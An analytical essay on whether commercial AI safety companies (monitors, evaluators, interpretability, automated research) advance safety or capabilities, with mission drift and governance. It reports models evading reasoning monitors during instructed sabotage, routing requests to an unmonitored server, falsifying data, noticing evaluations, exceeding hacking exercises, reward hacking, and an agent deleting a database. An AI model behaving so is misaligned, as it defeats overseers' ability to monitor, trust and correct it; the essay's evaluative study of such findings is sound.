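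Goodfire limits what customers can do with Silico. For example, a customer can remove the safety training from a small open model, but not from a very large one that could do real damage. Such rules can stop a customer from building a weapon, but they aren't meant to stop a customer from training a better model, which is one of Silico's selling points. Balsam himself wants AI to slow down and has signed a letter calling for international cooperation to slow it. He still thinks using today's training techniques on properties that are critical to alignment would be a bad idea.

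Goodfire also gives much of its research away. In October 2026 its researcher Nick Cammarata argued that individual neurons are far easier to understand than most people had thought. He estimated that about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons in an early language model had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Nanda doubted that understanding single neurons would give a complete picture, since harmless ones might do something harmful in combination. *I Can See Everything* called Cammarata's work an important advance but described some of the excitement about it as excessive. If Cammarata is right, the same research will help auditors inspect models and help every developer improve them.

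### Software that automates research

Coordinal Research, Jacques Thibodeau and Ronak Mehta's organisation, worked on a tool that is even harder to confine to safety. The tool would take a research plan, do the background reading, write the code, run the experiments and report the results. In its funding proposal, the organisation argued that others were already automating capabilities research and that safety research would fall further behind unless it was automated too.

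None of those steps is specific to safety, so Coordinal planned to let only vetted alignment researchers use the software. It would publish the findings and code from each project, but not the system that produced them. This could work for a small non-profit, but a company that has to grow would find it harder to turn away customers. Coordinal became a for-profit company in 2025 after raising $125,000.

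The founders parted that October. In early 2026 Mehta tried to prove the software's worth on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR on which the starting program scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. The average score rose from 0.55 to 1.62 over a month, with about $30,000 spent on computing. METR designed RE-Bench to show how close AI is to automating AI research, so Coordinal was working to raise a score meant to serve as a warning. A year earlier, in *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, Thibodeau had asked whether evaluations of automated AI research, or software that turns models into agents, might be harmful whatever their purpose.

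Coordinal probably did little harm. A friend of Mehta's who tried the app couldn't work out how to use it, and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving turned down a proposed budget of $1 million in April 2026. Mehta has since put the organisation into hibernation. Meanwhile, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had made several of Coordinal's tools redundant. If frontier developers build such tools anyway, a startup that builds them a few months earlier adds little to either capabilities or safety.

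Large developers have since shown that AI agents can do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had agents work on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

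Agents are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of the pairs, only about nine more than guessing would give. The estimate for humans was 77%. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

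These results suggest that automated research may help capabilities research more than safety research. The agents did well where they could try an idea, measure the result and try again, and capabilities research has many more problems of that kind. A developer can see within hours whether a change makes a model better at programming, but has no agreed way to measure whether a plan would keep a far more capable AI under control. Capabilities researchers need good judgement too, so the advantage may be modest. Still, a company that wants to speed up safety research in particular would do better to work on ways to judge that research than on another system that runs experiments.

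### How easily safety use can be separated

The tools differ mainly in who can use them and in whether anything except the owner's rules keeps them to safety work.

| Tool | Who can use it | Use for safety | Other use | Ease of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for agents | Any organisation that runs agents | Blocks and records harmful actions | Makes agents fit for more jobs | Fairly easy, unless its records become training data |
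| Test for dangerous abilities | Developers, governments, insurers | Warns before a release | Gives developers a score to raise | Possible if the tasks stay secret |
| Test for useful abilities | Developers and buyers | Exposes unreliable models | Shows developers what to improve | Hard |
| Interpretability for inspection | Anyone with access to a model's internals | Finds hidden faults | Finds weak or wasteful parts | Hard, since one diagnosis serves both |
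| Interpretability in training | Anyone who trains models | Blocks harmful lessons | Teaches more from less data | Very hard, and it may spoil a held-out test |
| Automated research | Anyone the owner admits | Runs safety experiments | Runs any other AI experiment | Only by restricting access |

A monitor leaves the model unchanged, so it mostly affects capabilities through sales. A company that sells monitors can serve frontier developers without giving them a better way to train, which is why McGrath wanted to keep that option open. At the other extreme, keeping automated research from advancing capabilities depends entirely on the owner's willingness to refuse customers.

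*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of language models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capabilities and with the amount of computing used in training. A company that raises its customers' scores on such a benchmark may just be making their models more capable. But a correlation across models doesn't show that every method of improving the safety score has this effect. Prasad and colleagues, for example, cut hallucinations by more than half while general benchmark scores stayed level.

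Founders could run the same comparison on their own products by testing a customer's model on general benchmarks before and after applying the tool. This would miss some of the effect, because a tool can also make training cheaper or faster without changing the final score. Goodfire's probes, for example, didn't change Gemma's benchmark scores but provided a reward signal at about a ninetieth of the usual cost. A developer could use similarly cheap rewards to teach a model many things besides honesty.

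## What safety products contribute to safety

A product that brings frontier developers some money, customers or better technology can still be worth building if it makes advanced AI much less dangerous. *The case for AGI safety products*, by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, gives the most detailed argument that some products do this. By AGI, Hobbhahn means AI that can, for example, competently run a safety research project that would take a human expert six months or more. He looks for these products in evaluations, monitoring, interpretability, red-teaming and computer security.

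### Hobbhahn's four arguments

Hobbhahn's main argument is that customers now sometimes want what safety requires. Since late 2024, researchers have observed "baby versions" of failures that theorists had predicted, such as models that scheme against their instructions. Customers occasionally encounter these failures too, as when a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a user's database. A business that wants to prevent such losses has a reason to pay for a monitor, and the monitor's developers can learn from every failure it catches.

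Hobbhahn also expects safety to become a large market, because the people overseeing AI will need tools to keep it safe as it does more of the economy's work. He compares this with computer security, which he puts at 5–10% of the IT market. He says safety's share could be much lower if alignment turns out to be easy, or much higher if safety becomes the only obstacle to using AI. Companies and governments have had more influence over most fields than non-profits have, so he wants people who understand extreme risks to run some of the leading safety companies.

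Another argument is that venture funding could help safety work scale faster. Hobbhahn expected that by 2026 or 2027 an organisation could spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work, such as software that designs and runs its own evaluations. He thinks donors should pay for some of this, but guesses that venture investors move faster on average. The argument applies more to red-teaming than to most research, because a program can check whether an attack worked and then try thousands more.

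Hobbhahn argues that even if safety is profitable, purely commercial firms would provide it too late without help from people who worry about catastrophe. Somebody often has to create a market before customers know they want the product, and most people who understand the risks work for non-profits or frontier developers. A firm that responds only to customer demand would also wait for failures to happen before acting, which would not help prevent a catastrophe.

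*Why AI Safety should be for-profit* offers some support for this, listing AI companies that acted only after serious harm. For example, xAI restricted its Grok image generator after users had made millions of sexualised images and California's attorney general had opened an investigation. But the reply also limits Hobbhahn's main argument. If customers pay only to prevent failures they have already seen, a founder has to fund the rest of the safety work out of profits, and Hobbhahn himself warns that those profits can draw a company away from its safety goals.

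### Whether the methods carry over

Hobbhahn calls transfer a "load-bearing" assumption. A product contributes to safety only if it works on later AI, not only today's, and if solving customers' problems also helps with catastrophic ones.

He thinks later AI will resemble today's because he expects AGI to come from the same basic methods, scaled up. Software for running evaluations would then need little change, and much of computer security would still apply because it depends on what a system can access, whatever its design. He says anyone who rejects this assumption should also reject his argument.

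Customers' problems overlap only partly with catastrophic ones. A bank wants to stop a model leaking account details, while a safety researcher may want to know whether a model used inside a frontier developer is secretly working against its staff. Hobbhahn sees overlap where both problems require the same method, not yet developed, since an accurate monitor for one kind of failure is easy to adapt to another. He also sees overlap where a single measure solves both problems, as when access controls that stop a dishonest employee can also stop a misaligned model.

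He thinks theoretical work fails the condition because it has no clear business case and investors would push the organisation towards something that does. He thinks the same is true of most work on AI governance, although a consultancy might help companies or governments with it. Some research could support a small business that would never grow enough to interest venture investors.

Critics of evaluation companies doubt that the companies' methods would work on superhuman systems. Nobody can test that yet, but recent models provide some evidence about how long particular methods keep working. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares a model released in September with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. OpenAI asked models to follow rules about this text, such as alternating capital and small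 letters. In reasoning of about a thousand tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When OpenAI told Astra not to think about a history question, its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it still gave the right answer.

A model with that much control over its reasoning could hide a plan from a monitor. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to sabotage a reconstruction of the company's systems while doing ordinary coding work. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the model's reasoning. A specialised monitor that also saw the model's actions caught nearly all of the sabotage, although OpenAI put little weight on how many false alarms it raised. In one case the monitor missed, Astra sent requests to an unmonitored server and presented the change as a narrow test.

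These results favour products that monitor an agent's actions over those that monitor its reasoning. Hobbhahn had similarly predicted that code and other exchanges with outside systems would stay readable for longer than a model's reasoning. The decline has continued, since GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading some reasoning monitors, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This evidence does not show whether a monitor could recognise a harmful action that a superhuman system had designed to look harmless.

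### Capital, customers and distribution

Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes argued in 2026 that companies have better access to money, information and users than non-profits. Landes works at BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses and helps people found companies. Mawby and Landes put venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. Flapping Airplanes, a young AI lab, raised $180 million in one round, roughly what some of the largest funders of AI safety give away in a year.

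Non-profits also depend on a small number of funders. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit* gives the example of the FTX Future Fund, which granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months before it collapsed in 2022. A company that loses one investor can look for another if it has a good business case.

The comparison between venture funding and philanthropy is less favourable to companies than it looks. Flapping Airplanes is not a safety company, so its funding round mainly shows that investors like AI. A commenter on *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* pointed out that the $67 billion the post counted as AI investment already paid for a good deal of monitoring, security and interpretability. The author agreed, and said the real point was that the safety field made too little use of commercial markets.

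A safety company's funding isn't all for safety research. When Gray Swan (2026) raised $40 million in May, it planned to expand its sales operations, work more closely with frontier developers and hire people to help organisations deploy AI quickly and securely. If a tenth of the money went to research on catastrophic risk, it would equal a $4 million grant, and a quarter would equal a $10 million grant. Even a small share may be a gain, because most of these investors would never have given the money to a non-profit. But the gain shrinks if the company hires its researchers from non-profits, and Mawby and Landes's case depends on companies adding people to the field.

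They also value sales as a source of information. A founder whose product nobody wants finds out quickly, while a researcher can spend years on the wrong problem as long as grantmakers stay convinced. Sales are a good test of a tool that blocks data leaks, because customers can see whether the leaks stop, but a poor test of a tool meant to catch an AI that hides its intentions until it is powerful, because no customer has encountered such an AI.

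Their argument about distribution is more convincing. When somebody pays by card, the shop's payment processor, the card network and the bank can each check for fraud. An AI agent's request also passes through several companies' software, and each company can add a safeguard. Once such safeguards are on sale, governments can require businesses to buy them. A research paper can't protect thousands of businesses unless somebody turns it into software and maintains that software. These products help most with misuse and accidents among AI's users. They do less about a dangerous model inside a frontier developer, where Hobbhahn still thinks safety work has the most influence.

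### What outside tests found

System cards are better evidence of how developers use these products than the sellers' announcements. Gray Swan, founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, says 11 recent cards cite it. OpenAI and Anthropic use it to measure indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read.

For Astra's card, Gray Swan tested the model with 1,810 attacks from its public contests. An attacker given 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed an estimated 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for Sol. In OpenAI's in-house test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. The two figures measure different things, but if each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks therefore seem to have exposed weaknesses that OpenAI's test mostly missed.

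Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company. But Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models on safety tests of coding and computer use, so its good result on the Gray Swan benchmark didn't mean the model was safer in general.

Irregular, a security company, measures how well AI models can hack real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and databases, which Irregular is reporting to the makers. Reporting these flaws improves security even if it changes nothing about Astra.

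OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical" and strengthened its safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. Irregular's tests were part of the assessment but probably not decisive, because the rating concerns attacks on hardened systems and Irregular saw none succeed against a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts did see such attacks succeed. Astra found a way into a browser in 29 hours, adapted the attack to the official release in another 12, and broke through an operating system's protections within 12 hours. OpenAI had also begun to tighten security once it suspected Astra might reach the threshold.

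Outside testing can cause harm too. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations. It blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left test systems connected to the internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model that sometimes tries to evade oversight*.

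Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. That would be a large improvement if Astra behaved the same way outside tests. But in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, its reasoning showed that it knew it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. OpenAI included this warning in Astra's card and released the model.

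Alice's contribution is harder to judge because, as Dina notes, its chief executive cited confidentiality and declined to say which of its clients' models it had tested. Alice may have prevented serious failures, but outsiders can't tell what it found or whether its clients changed anything.

### Whether the tests lend developers credibility

Some critics fear that evaluation companies make unsafe developers look responsible. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how this could happen. It warns that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but also praises OpenAI's "commitment to testing and security". Gray Swan advertises itself as trusted by every major frontier developer, so losing their goodwill would hurt its sales to other businesses. These are reasons to read both companies' findings with caution, though they don't show that either company softened them.

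Published unfavourable results are the best answer to this objection. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of public benchmarks that it funds itself and controls editorially, unlike its private work for developers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of the tracker's tests for reward hacking and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Nvidia had helped to develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, yet Gray Swan reported that one of Nvidia's models was the most vulnerable to prompt injection, with a 94.3% chance of compromise over 15 attacks. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both Gray Swan customers, took the seven best places for reward hacking. A sceptic might suspect favouritism, although two Google models did best on prompt injection.

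Apollo's next project at OpenAI should also be a better test than three days with a nearly finished model. Six Apollo specialists will spend four months looking for signs of sabotage by OpenAI's models, with access to some of its code, training data and intermediate models, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. The start date is unknown. OpenAI can limit what the specialists see and require them to remove confidential evidence from their two reports, but it can't suppress a conclusion for being unfavourable. Readers may therefore learn that Apollo found a problem without being able to check how serious it was.

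However, publishing bad results doesn't stop a release. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the outside findings in Astra's card show strong evidence of misalignment, despite OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Its main example comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more clearly, Astra went beyond the exercise in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so AISI is still investigating how it would behave outside a simulation.

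### Who would have done the work otherwise

An outside testing company adds little to safety if developers would have run the same tests themselves. Astra's card suggests that developers already do much of this testing. Four unnamed private companies searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. One part of this in-house work used about 200,000 GPU hours, not counting the computing used to run the attacking models. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, which a well-funded startup could afford. But OpenAI's staff could also read Astra's chain of thought and the internal rules behind its safeguards, and a startup can't buy that access unless OpenAI agrees to sell it.

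This evidence weakens both the objection about homework and the case for the companies. They don't seem to save OpenAI much work, and their tests haven't clearly changed its decisions. Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 came closer to changing a developer's decision, but Apollo was then a non-profit. Anthropic said it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's large increase in capabilities. An outside test is most useful when a developer has overlooked something or has a reason not to publish it, so independence matters more than the amount of testing.

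Independent testing doesn't have to come from a company. AISI produced some of the most worrying results on Astra. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that AISI's tests for Anthropic found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested Astra's biological safeguards and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but also refused more harmless ones. Good software can come from outside business too. Hobbhahn praises Inspect, an evaluation tool from AISI, and Docent, which the non-profit Transluce built for examining agents' behaviour, though he thinks companies could have built both.

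Companies have a better chance of adding to safety with monitoring, because every organisation that uses agents may need it. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post asked whether a purely profit-driven AI company's capabilities team would build the same product. For monitors, the answer is partly yes. OpenAI now checks Astra's work for signs of misalignment and can pause a conversation when it detects a serious problem. Its coding product, Codex, can also use a second model to review certain risky commands and block them before they run.

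An independent monitor such as Apollo's Watcher could still apply one set of rules to agents from several developers, and its seller has less reason to excuse a particular developer's model. It could also cover gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, which runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and can't automatically pause some requests that arrive through OpenAI's programming interface. How much a startup adds depends on how soon developers or free tools would have closed such gaps without it. Mawby and Landes doubt that somebody always fills a gap quickly. They point out that online payments had existed since the 1990s, but nobody made them easy for software developers to add until Stripe, founded in 2010.

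The data that safety products collect from customers may be harder to replace than the software. The same commenter thought monitors could collect many reproducible examples of misalignment in realistic work, which safety researchers badly need. Frontier developers can study their own models' traffic, but an independent company could compare failures across all of these developers' models. But the examples may contain customers' private code, and the commenter saw no easy way to share them with researchers.

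## Whether profit pulls safety companies off course

An independent monitor or test helps safety only while the company behind it keeps making that kind of product. Mission drift is a company's gradual move from its founding purpose towards whatever sells. A founder who never decides to abandon that purpose can still make a series of sensible commercial decisions and end up running an ordinary software business, or one that speeds up AI development.

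### How the pull works

Venture investors need a few very large successes. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 startups and 19 of them fail. The last one has to return 20 times its $10 million for the fund to break even, and 60 times to triple the fund. A safety company that returned three times its investors' money would be a decent business, but to this fund it would be almost as bad as a failure. The fund would rather the company try for a much larger market, even with a small chance of success.

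Customers add to the pressure. Only a few frontier developers buy tests of the most advanced models, so a company that sells such tests can't easily refuse what they ask for. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn imagines a company that sets out to sell safety evaluations to developers, who also want capability evaluations and training environments (simulated, automatically scored tasks that a model practises on). These are more profitable than safety evaluations, so the company makes more of them.

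Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026 to build environments that train and test agents, and its backers included insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). An evaluation company has most of the skills it would need to enter the market for these environments.

Hobbhahn gives two other examples. A company that builds safety monitors may find that customers pay more to learn how capable their agents are, and shift its work to that. Or a company may switch from serving frontier developers to serving ordinary businesses, as he had warned in his reply to Ho's list, and end up working on problems that have little to do with advanced AI. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) report in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* that even after the Hugging Face break-in, startups were more concerned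 about cybersecurity than existential risk.

Training environments can directly speed up AI development. A company that leaves frontier testing to sell compliance software to banks probably does little damage, but it stops using what its founders know about catastrophic risk.

Hobbhahn, who runs a company exposed to these pressures, worries about his own motivated reasoning. Almost every decision to trade safety for profit comes with an argument that it will help safety in the long run. Selling capability environments might pay for more safety research, and monitoring ordinary faults might teach a company to build better monitors for dangerous ones. He thinks both arguments can be true, which makes it hard for a founder to notice when they aren't. A founder could at least check the funding argument by setting a deadline for the safety budget to grow.

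A commenter on Hobbhahn's post thought safety founders worry too much about drifting from their mission. Many successful startups end up selling something they hadn't planned to, so a founder could build whatever sells, then return to safety a year later with more capital and a large team. Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes argue that drift can be useful if the original mission was a mistake. But returning to safety works only if the founders still control the company and want to go back after a year of hiring people and signing customers for something else.

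Founders who expect very powerful AI also face a temptation that Habryka described in the discussion under *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*. He said that members of his community who simply look for profit will tend to find it in the technologies the community fears most.

### The track record

The participant in that discussion who called every for-profit company founded by safety-conscious people net negative also thought such people were starting too many companies. They were confident that the median idea someone believes to be net positive is net negative. But they later limited their claim about these companies' record to generalist frontier developers, so it no longer applied to most companies that sell safety tools.

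Mawby replies to another critic that there are too few examples to show a pattern of failure. That argument is convenient for someone building a safety company, but he is right that the sample is small. It is also biased, because people remember companies that became huge and forget small ones that kept to their purpose or closed quietly. The small sample doesn't show that safety companies usually stay on course, either.

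Anthropic is the most cited example. In 2022 its co-founder Dario Amodei said that it should build models close to the state of the art, because researchers need them to study the problems of advanced AI, but that it shouldn't race ahead, build bigger models than other organisations or add to the excitement about them. By February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and it was competing for the lead. It had also revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, and dropped what many readers had taken to be a commitment to pause at certain levels of risk. Anthropic argued that if one company holds back alone, less responsible ones will get ahead.

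That argument may be correct, but it is the kind Hobbhahn warns about, because it can be used to justify almost any step a competitor has already taken. In Anthropic's defence, Mawby pointed out that the company had used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Anthropic also pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with the same promise. A small safety company would have been unlikely to get that promise from OpenAI.

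Anthropic doesn't resemble a tool company much. Its founders planned from the start to train models near the frontier, which takes enormous sums, and it sells the capabilities of those models. The critic who guessed that Anthropic had shortened timelines by three to five months blamed its competition with OpenAI, and a company that sells monitors doesn't compete in that way. But a tool company does share Anthropic's need to satisfy investors and its habit of comparing itself with less careful rivals.

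Mechanize's products are closer to those of a tool company. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch AI in 2022, left with his colleagues Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil to start Mechanize in April 2025. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) put the world's wages at around $60 trillion a year and wrote that they wanted to automate all paid work as soon as possible. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the announcement drew heavy criticism.

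Mechanize sells AI developers training environments in which a model has to, for example, debug an application or restructure a program. This is the market that Hobbhahn thinks could tempt an evaluation company.

But Mechanize's founders announced its purpose on the first day, so the company didn't drift. Epoch AI didn't turn into Mechanize either. Three people who had studied AI progress for the research group decided to speed it up. That fits Habryka's point about temptation better than it fits the usual account of investors corrupting a company.

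Haize Labs better fits Hobbhahn's example of a company that turns to ordinary businesses. Leonard Tang co-founded it in 2024, and it worked on red-teaming and safeguards with frontier developers. Beacon Software, a Canadian holding company, bought it in September 2026. *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Haize's team will now build AI for Beacon's 45 software companies, whose customers range "from campgrounds to construction companies". Tang will lead the AI operating system that Beacon installs across them.

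Haize's deal with Beacon probably won't bring advanced AI much sooner, and the campgrounds may get more reliable software. But frontier developers have one fewer outside team looking for ways to break their models. The companies didn't disclose the terms, so it isn't clear whether Haize needed the money or its founders preferred the new work. Tang said the harder problem was making AI useful to businesses outside the Fortune 500.

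### When a frontier developer buys the company

A safety company can also change course suddenly if it is sold. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI applications to find weaknesses such as data leaks and jailbreaks. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on the software. OpenAI planned to build it into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses, and to keep developing the open-source version.

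Developers had also used Promptfoo to compare models from different companies, including Anthropic and Google, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026). OpenAI therefore gained control of a tool that its customers use to choose between it and its rivals. The code is open, so other people can inspect it or continue their own version, which limits the damage. Businesses that use Frontier will get Promptfoo as part of the platform, which may make testing more common and should make OpenAI's agents easier to sell.

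In October 2026 Anthropic bought Opaque Systems (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). Opaque's technology lets AI systems work with sensitive data while the hardware keeps that data protected. Promptfoo and Opaque show that frontier developers want to own security and testing tools, though neither is a clear case of a company founded to prevent catastrophe. Such deals are still a small part of the security market. Of the 426 mergers and acquisitions SecurityWeek counted in 2025, 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024.

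Goodfire could have been the largest case. Altman spoke with the company several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, according to The Information. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than four times its February valuation, ITHome notes. Goodfire's managers chose to stay independent because the company might be worth more that way. Mowshowitz invited readers to draw their own conclusions about the managers' motives. If the reason was purely commercial, a higher offer might have succeeded.

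Goodfire's independence keeps its tools available to several developers, but it doesn't make Goodfire an auditor. ITPro reported that its work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. An acquisition by OpenAI could have improved safety there by giving the interpretability team steadier access to OpenAI's models. But other developers and the public would have lost more, because OpenAI could have kept the best methods to itself.

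### Ways to hold a company to its purpose

Founders can start with a non-profit, then turn it into a company only if they find a product that serves both customers and safety. Donors usually want to improve the world, while customers mostly want to solve their own problems, so a donor-funded group is freer to work out what matters. Several non-profits have later become companies. Apollo Research and Elicit both said they converted so that they could grow. Luthien, another safety non-profit, converted partly because Seldon Lab, a programme for new safety startups, accepted only for-profits, and partly because grants arrived too slowly. These may be good reasons, but a programme's entry rules don't show that customers will pay for work that improves safety.

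Hobbhahn suggests that a funder pay for six months of exploration, with the money becoming a donation if the founders choose a non-profit or an investment if they choose a company. This would let the founders test their idea before committing to a legal form.

Apollo Research's conversion from a non-profit to a company protected its donors' money fairly well. An outside firm valued the non-profit's intellectual property, and the new company bought it at that price. Apollo had also said publicly since 2023 that it might convert. These steps prevent investors from getting charitable work for free, but they don't determine what the company will sell.

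The new company is a public benefit corporation, and so are OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests the form doesn't keep a company away from frontier AI development. Carol, the main writer of a forum post in favour of for-profits, concedes that the law does little to make such companies put the public benefit first. But she thinks the form gives directors some protection when investors press them to maximise profit.

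As a further safeguard, Apollo reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI. Mission directors would hold one seat of three or two of six, so the other directors could outvote them, and the announcement doesn't mention a veto. Kokotajlo can still ask awkward questions, and his resignation would be a public warning.

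Limits on profit are meant to weaken the profit incentive directly. One participant in Thibodeau's discussion suggested that a startup could sell an option to buy it for a billion dollars. If the company became worth more than that, the option holder would buy it and keep the difference, so its founders and investors would gain nothing by raising its value further. Another participant answered that OpenAI had tried something like this with its profit cap and had failed. The first participant thought OpenAI had done the opposite, because investors who can receive at most 100 times their money want strategies that would return far more than that if they worked.

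This explanation is only partly right. Without a cap, a 10% chance of returning 100 times the investment and a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times are both worth 10 times the investment on average. With the cap, the second bet is worth only as much as the investment, so the cap makes the most extreme bets less attractive. But the cap has no effect until the company is enormous. The table shows what an investor would receive after paying $10 million for 10% of a company, assuming the share stays at 10%.

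| Company's later value | Ordinary shares | Cap of 100 times | Option to buy at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $2 billion | $200 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| $20 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |

The cap matters only once the company is worth $10 billion, eight times Goodfire's value in February. The option matters from $1 billion. But the option limits the investor to 10 times the original investment, and the fund with 19 failures needs 20 times to break even. That fund would have to pay half as much for its share or invest elsewhere. A limit low enough to change a company's behaviour therefore also reduces the venture money that made founding a company attractive. Employees' shares would be worth less too, which would make hiring harder.

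Much also depends on who holds the option. If Goodfire had sold one before its February round, the holder could have bought the company for $1 billion and perhaps sold it to OpenAI for more than $5 billion. A frontier developer would be a terrible holder, since it could take control just as the technology became important. An AI safety charity would be better, though it would also face a large financial temptation.

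Refusing certain customers is simpler, but refusing certain products is usually the better rule. A company that won't serve frontier developers can't help them train more capable models, but it also can't make those models safer, which was one of Goodfire's reasons for not ruling them out as customers. An evaluation company could instead sell safety tests to anyone, promise never to build training environments, and forbid customers by contract to train on the tests. This would directly address Hobbhahn's example of an evaluator that slides into capabilities work.

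A safety company that promises not to sell training environments gives up revenue, and the promise may have little effect on AI progress because developers can buy environments from Mechanize or Bespoke instead. Its main benefit is that the company's staff keep working on safety. Outsiders can also check it more easily than a general commitment to the public good, since anyone can see whether the company has started to advertise training environments. A new owner could abandon the promise, however, so it is more likely to last if the founders also keep enough votes to refuse a sale.

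### Grant-funded groups drift too

Non-profits avoid these pressures but have incentives of their own. Mawby and Landes argue that researchers chase papers at prestigious conferences, try to please grantmakers and build empires. Carol says more generally that any organisation's goals tend to drift towards whatever pays for it. A non-profit may also go three to twelve months between fundraising rounds, and its funders have to guess what would be good for people in the future, so mistakes can last a long time.

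Funders also wait for one another. A staff member of Manifund, a non-profit that directs money to AI safety projects, described "funder chicken", in which each funder asks why the other isn't paying, sometimes for months. A grantmaker replied that this should matter less as more money arrives, and also thought a company's board is under more pressure to neglect the public good than a charitable funder is. That comparison seems right, because a customer who buys a monitoring tool usually isn't trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe, while a funder is, though it may misjudge what reduces that risk.

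The difference between safety companies and non-profits may shrink as AI companies become a larger source of donations. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and some of it will probably go to AI safety groups. A non-profit that depends on this money would find it harder to conclude that governments should restrict Anthropic, even if no donor asked it to keep quiet. Groups whose work suits the donors will also receive more money and grow faster.

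OpenAI's programme for outside evaluators allows a direct comparison between the two legal forms. On 29 September 2026 Apollo Research wrote that meaningful external testing requires evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it accepted much less access, under terms that let OpenAI choose which of its staff Apollo speaks to and withhold information for security or to protect its intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but critics elsewhere made similar complaints. Boise State Public Radio quoted Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety group, who pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages.

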